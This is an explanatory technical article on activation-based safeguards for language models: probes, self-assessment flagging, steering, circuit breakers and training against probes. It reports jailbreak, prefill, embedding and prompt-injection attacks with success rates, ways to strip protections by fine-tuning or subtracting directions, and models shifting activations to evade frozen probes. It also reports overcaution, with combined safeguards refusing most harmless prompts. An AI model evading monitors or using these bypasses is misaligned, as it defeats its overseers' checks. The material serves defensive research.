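| Middle-layer probe and a system prompt urging refusal | 67% | 76% | 73% |

Adding a second probe gave no measurable extra protection, although the prediction was for a small gain. The 2% result for all seven safeguards combined is fragile because it depends almost entirely on the text classifier, which was much weaker against attacks in which a language model rewrote the request.

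Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between safeguards, but chance can explain it for the pairs that include a probe. Each search fails on some requests by bad luck, so counting only requests that succeeded in two separate searches makes the prediction too low. If two runs with no safeguard each had a success rate of 74% and the correlation between them was 0.62, the same method would predict 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, which is also about 67%.

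Interactions between the safeguards clearly did matter for harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, at least one caused a refusal for 60 of the prompts. The full combination refused 83, including 23 for which no single safeguard had caused a refusal. Two of the safeguards change what the model does, one by adding a system prompt and the other by making it answer several altered copies of the request. Together they seem to have produced refusals that neither produced alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them needlessly, the combination refused 398.

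An operator who adds a probe to existing safeguards should test the complete system with both attacks and harmless traffic. A probe that only reads activations does not change the other safeguards' inputs. But if another safeguard rewrites the prompt, the activations the probe reads can change, and its threshold may then be wrong.

### Checks after the reply

Some safeguards check for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute, for much the same reason that a probe does. The server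 has already processed the conversation and stored the results, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%, which would be far too high for blocking replies. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic uses the flags only to select conversations for investigation and relies on other safeguards to block harm as it happens.

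The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so an attack that evades both is not counted as a miss. Self-assessment could also fail in the same cases as a probe, because both depend on the same model's processing of the same text. A disguise that stops Claude from recognising a harmful request might lower the probe's score and also lead Claude to assess the conversation as safe. But an attacker who has only learned to avoid the direction that the probe measures might still produce a conversation that Claude recognises as harmful when asked. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, which suggests that it sometimes fails in different cases from Anthropic's other checks.

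### Failures that disable every safeguard

Even classifiers that make different mistakes will all fail if an exchange never reaches them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the whole path from the user's request to the classifiers' decision.

A gap in coverage can have the same effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an Anthropic risk report about the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. An earlier report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access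 to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

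## Using activations to harden the model itself

A probe protects only the exchanges it checks, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the probe. Developers have therefore also used activations to change how the model behaves. They can steer it towards refusal while it runs, or fine-tune it so that it answers harmful requests with a refusal or useless text.

### Steering towards refusal

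The simplest method adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations for every request. This can stop harmful replies, but Arditi and colleagues found that it also makes models refuse harmless requests.

Steering only some activations should do less damage. SafeFlow (2025) leaves an activation unchanged if every probe in a set scores it as safe, and otherwise moves it towards the region that the probes score as safe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared SafeFlow and plain steering with fine-tuning against probes on Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning gave a better trade-off between harmlessness and usefulness than either kind of steering at each of four training-set sizes, from 500 to 5,000 pairs of examples.

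Steering is quick to set up and easy to adjust because it doesn't change the model's weights. For the same reason, it gives no protection against someone who runs their own copy of the model without it.

### When steering for another purpose weakens refusal

Developers also steer models to make them more helpful or control the format of their replies. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this steering makes models easier to jailbreak. They computed one vector that made models more willing to answer harmless requests and another that made them reply in JSON, a format for structured data. The attackers could only send text and see the replies.

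Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector lowered Gemma 7B's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON replies from 69% to 81%. But both made models more likely to help with harmful requests. With the compliance vector, Llama 3 8B gave harmful help on 38.5% of plain HarmBench requests, up from 2%. With the JSON vector, the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 0% to 11.5%.

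Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 77% of 400 requests without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only 50 requests, and the JSON vector added two successes for one attack and three for the other.

The compliance result is unsurprising, because that vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON result is more worrying, because a reply's format has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the vector overlaps with the direction the model uses to recognise harm. If w is that direction, adding a·v to an activation changes its score along w by a(w·v). With w = (3, 4), v = (1, −1) and a = 5, the score falls by 5, which could put a harmful request below the threshold for refusal.

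Their measurements give this explanation some support. Steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the reply, where a model typically starts to refuse or comply. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, about 60% of the steered harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of a dividing line, but this figure is less reliable because the plotting method distorts distances.

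The same arithmetic applies to a probe that reads the steered activations, so an operator who adds or changes a steering vector should recheck the probe's threshold. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model for jailbreaks before release. In a preliminary experiment, they reduced the side effect by including harmful prompts in the data used to compute the vector. All three models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so the size of the effect on newer models is unknown.

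### Circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to begin its reply with a refusal. If an attack gets past that refusal, the model can often still write the harmful content. Zou, Phan and colleagues tried to disrupt the activations the model needs to write such content, regardless of the attack used (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024).

Their main method, representation rerouting, fine-tunes the model on two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, and the other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, some refusals. For a harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the activation in the original model and the activation in the model under training, or zero if the similarity is negative:

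max(0, h_new·h_old / (||h_new|| ||h_old||))

If h_old = (3, 4) and h_new = (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If training moves h_new to (4, −3), the similarity is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and the rerouting loss is also 0. The new activation is then at right angles to the old one, and the model tends to break off or write nonsense. For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two activations, so training keeps them close together. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start of training, and the two losses have equal weight by the end.

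Zou and colleagues got harmful activations from a model that normally refuses by removing the user's request and keeping only the harmful reply. This teaches the model to stop partway through harmful text while still refusing harmful requests.

The tests covered plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. The improvement was especially large for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. These succeeded 84.9% of the time against the original Llama and 3.3% of the time against the hardened version. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed, falling from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. A Mistral model trained against one kind of suffix attack had a higher average attack success rate, 31.7%, and a lower MT-Bench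 score, 6.00.

Circuit breakers can interfere with an existing probe. A probe with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 scores the old activation in the example at 20 but the rerouted one at −5, so it would not flag the rerouted one. A developer who adds circuit breakers will therefore probably need to retrain any probe that reads the affected layers.

### Training on disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training, which researchers applied to jailbreaks in 2024, trains a model to resist attacks by changing its activations directly. Each training step first searches for the change δ, up to a fixed length, that makes the model most likely to comply with a harmful request. It then updates the weights so that the model refuses even when δ is present. Text attacks must also work by changing activations, so δ can stand in for attacks the developer has not thought of. But the training covers only changes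 within that limit at the chosen layers, and a short edit to a prompt can change the activations by a large amount.

Refusal-feature adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues also proposed in 2024, avoids the search. It removes the refusal direction from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. This takes much less compute and targets a change that many jailbreaks cause. It may be weak because it relies on a single direction. Piras and colleagues found that removing several directions at once worked far better than removing one, so a model that has learned to refuse without one direction may still depend on others.

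### What later tests found

The first evaluation of circuit breakers included an attack in which someone running the model sets the input vectors directly, without finding words that produce them. It succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral and 9.6% against Llama. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the attack with a better search and raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also checked 20 replies per request and counted a success if any was harmful, the attack succeeded for every request.

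This attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so it does not show a weakness specific to circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for a closed model, whose users can send only text. For an open model, it is a realistic threat that the original figures greatly underestimated.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red-teamers attack four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. One version used circuit breakers, another used latent adversarial training, and a third, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with related methods. For each of 240 harmful tasks, up to three people had 30 minutes each to find a jailbreak.

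The human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks against Cygnet, although no text attack in its original evaluation had worked. For the three defences with published weights, the researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a task as broken if any succeeded. The human success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined automated rate. Successful human attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against circuit breakers and 17.3 minutes against latent adversarial training. More than nine in ten successful human attacks needed more than one message.

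Li and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated success rates too closely, because the human attackers could hold a conversation and the automated attacks had only one message. But real users can also hold a conversation. The automated tests also ranked the defences incorrectly, since Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks but worse against people.

### Activation Consistency Training

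A more recent method, Activation Consistency Training, trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2025 and tested it on jailbreaks. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) extended it to prompt injection, applied it to five open reasoning models and tested it against attackers trained for each model.

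Each training example is a pair of prompts. For jailbreaks, the pair is a plain harmful request and a version rewritten to get past the model's refusals. For prompt injection, the pair is a task with ordinary data and the same task with an instruction hidden in the data. The two prompts may end in completely different words, but the chat format adds the same tokens after both, usually about six, to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply.

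Training makes the activations at these tokens match. The loss for one pair is

Σ ||h_altered − h_clean||²

where the sum covers every layer and every shared token. The clean activations come from the original model and stay fixed. The researchers added harmless prompts, paired with themselves, to keep the model's ordinary behaviour from changing.

A model that refuses the plain request should then also refuse the disguised one. The method uses no human-written refusals, so matching the original model's activations offers no protection if that model would answer the plain request.

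The researchers compared this method with training on outputs, in which the model learns to answer the altered prompt with the reply it originally gave to the clean one. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and output training has to cover all of them, while activation training needs only the few shared tokens.

To test the defences, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each combination of model and defence. The attackers were small language models that received the target's replies but not its activations. The researchers trained each jailbreak attacker on 15 harmful requests, then gave it 40 attempts at each of 85 new ones. Each injection attacker had eight attempts at each of 108 new tasks. The table gives the share of requests or tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. The jailbreak figures also include the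 15 training requests.

| Model | Jailbreak, no defence | Jailbreak, activation training | Jailbreak, output training | Injection, no defence | Injection, activation training | Injection, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 100% | 63% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 96% | 59% | 94% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 91% | 50% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 37% | 57% |
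| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 100% | 96% | 98% |

Activation training was much better at stopping jailbreaks than at stopping injections. It nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks in three of the five models, but the injection attacker still succeeded on more than a third of tasks in every model. In the more detailed results, the injection attacker succeeded 100% of the time against Gemma with either defence.

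On the same injection benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded only 0.7% of the time against Qwen3 8B after activation training, while the trained attacker succeeded on 59% of tasks. The trained attacker's extra attempts explain little of this gap, since eight independent attempts at 0.7% each would succeed at least once only about 5% of the time. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training looked better than activation training against fixed injections, but activation training did better against the trained attackers.

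The protection also made the models less capable. Activation training against jailbreaks lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training. Activation training against injections lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 88.8% to 72.1%. Output training protected better against injections only on Phi-4, where it reduced accuracy on those ordinary tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

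Activation training seems to make the model decide to refuse before it starts to reason. Shah and colleagues replaced the trained models' reasoning with the original model's reasoning in favour of answering a harmful request. The models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of those with output training followed the inserted reasoning.

The average difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared tokens also served as a steering direction. Adding it to the original Qwen3 8B at the highest strength made the model refuse almost all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. At half that strength, the model refused almost no harmless prompts but only some jailbreaks. Subtracting the direction from the trained model made it comply with most jailbreaks, so someone with the weights can largely undo the training. The effect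 was this clear only in the two Qwen3 models.

Shah and colleagues did not test agents, or attacks that use the model's weights to improve a prompt.

### Training against a probe

A developer can also use a probe's score as the signal for fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026, tested this as the only safety training. The researchers studied harmfulness in a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed refusal, and in an early Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse. They studied honesty in Qwen3 14B.

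At each step, the model writes replies to harmful and harmless prompts, and the probe scores every token of each reply. A score z above zero means harmful. The loss is

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

where the average covers all the tokens in the replies. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6. A token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. This margin of 1 makes the training move activations clearly onto the harmless side, but it does not push them any further.

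The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's word probabilities are from the original's on ordinary conversations. Suppose the original gives each of two words a probability of 0.5. If the new model does the same, the divergence is zero, and if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, the model could lower the probe's score by ruining its activations.

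The researchers compared frozen probes with probes that they updated after every change to the model. To update a probe, they ran the same labelled examples through the changed model and trained the probe further on the new activations. They tried single linear probes and sets of 16 non-linear probes, any one of which could mark a token as harmful.

Training against frozen probes did not stop the models from giving harmful help, even though the probe loss fell to zero. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones across the fixed boundary. Suppose harmful replies originally score 3 and harmless ones −3. If training lowers every score by 4, harmful replies score −1 and the loss is zero, but the two kinds are still 6 apart and the model's behaviour need not have changed.

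Updating a probe moves its boundary to follow the activations, so simply shifting them no longer evades it. During training, the updated probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees, and the models' behaviour also changed.

The table gives average harmfulness on 40 requests, from 0 for no harmful help to 1 for full help. For comparison, it includes preference training, which trains the model to favour a harmless reply over a harmful reply to the same request.

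| Model and training | Plain request | Suffix attack | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no safety training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, preference training, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, preference training, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Mistral, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
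| Llama, refusal removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama, original safety training | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Llama, updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama, 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The prefill results are the most impressive. A prefill attack raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.59 in Llama with its original safety training, but hardly changed it in the version trained against 16 updated probes. The suffix results are weaker evidence because the attack was weak. Mistral without safety training scored 0.52 for harmfulness under the suffix attack, compared with 0.73 for a plain request, so low scores under this attack do not show that a model could withstand a better one.

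The models in the table kept at least 95% of their average score on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Training against probes also raised Qwen3 14B's honesty score on 100 prompts that pressed it to contradict its own beliefs, from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

### Harmless replies without refusals

The training reduced harmful assistance, but the models trained against updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful prompts. Instead, they often interpreted the request as something harmless. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other replies were programs with essential parts missing or, especially from Mistral, broken and repetitive text.

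This follows from the loss, which penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't define a good reply. A user with a legitimate question may get a confident answer to a different one, with no sign that the model avoided the original. The researchers tested 250 safe prompts for false refusals and found rates of 6% or less. Because that test counts refusals, it could miss harmless requests that the model reinterpreted without saying so. In the honesty experiment, the replies stayed coherent, and the model typically challenged a false claim or admitted what it had previously concealed.

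The lack of refusals may also explain why the models resisted directional ablation. An automated ablation tool raised the harmfulness of Llama with its original safety training from 0.09 to 0.76. In the models trained against updated probes, it changed harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07. The tool chooses the edit that leaves the fewest refusals, but these models had almost none to begin with, so it had little basis for choosing. An attacker who chose edits by how much harmful help the model gave might do better.

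Further fine-tuning easily removed the protection, even without harmful examples. After training on 400 harmless conversations, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in Llama trained against 16 updated probes, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 in Llama with its original safety training. A customer who fine-tunes the model could therefore remove the protection by accident. The researchers suggest that the new training may override the small change to the weights produced by the probes, though they did not test this.

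### Does training against a monitor destroy it?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against using interpretability tools as a training signal. A model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better, and its developers then lose the ability to notice. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied in 2026 that studying such training is reasonable because experiments can test both its benefits and its risks.

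When the probes were frozen, the model changed its activations until the probe stopped working, and harmful behaviour continued, as Mowshowitz had feared. But a developer could still build a new probe, so the researchers trained fresh linear probes on each finished model and measured how well they separated harmful from harmless replies, or dishonest from honest ones. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

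| Model and property | Before training | After training against one updated probe | After training against 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Results on three other kinds of data were similar, and the largest drop was 0.06. The study is therefore good evidence that the models still represented harmfulness and dishonesty in a way that a simple probe could detect. It does not support continuing to use an old probe, because training can change the activations from those the probe was trained on. The developer has to collect labelled examples, train a new probe and set a new threshold.

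Being able to train a new probe also doesn't show that the model behaves better. Fresh probes worked just as well on models trained against a frozen linear probe, with AUROCs of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, but those models were still harmful. Developers have to examine a model's behaviour separately to find out whether training improved it.

For the figures in the table, the test also used labeled harmful and harmless replies from an existing dataset, not replies from the newly trained model. The fresh probes could tell these replies apart as the model read them, but this doesn't show that they would catch the harmful replies the model still writes. One fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe, so it may have been partly detecting the subject. The study reports only AUROCs for the fresh probes, not detection rates at a low false positive rate.

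For deception, the labels are a problem because the examples came from models told to lie. A fresh probe trained on these examples was much worse at separating honest from dishonest answers on prompts that pressured the model to lie, with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model's training and between 0.69 and 0.72 afterwards. The probe was already a poor monitor for that kind of lie, and training the model made it only slightly worse.

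*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a related method, using a lie detector to label replies for preference training. The September 2026 study instead trained the model directly on the probe's score. Cundy and Gleave found that the model could become honest or learn to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy, the training algorithm and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The newer study found that the result can also depend on whether the probe is updated as the model changes. Its training lasted at most 50 steps, with a drift penalty throughout, so it does not show whether a model would learn to evade updated probes too under longer or stronger training.
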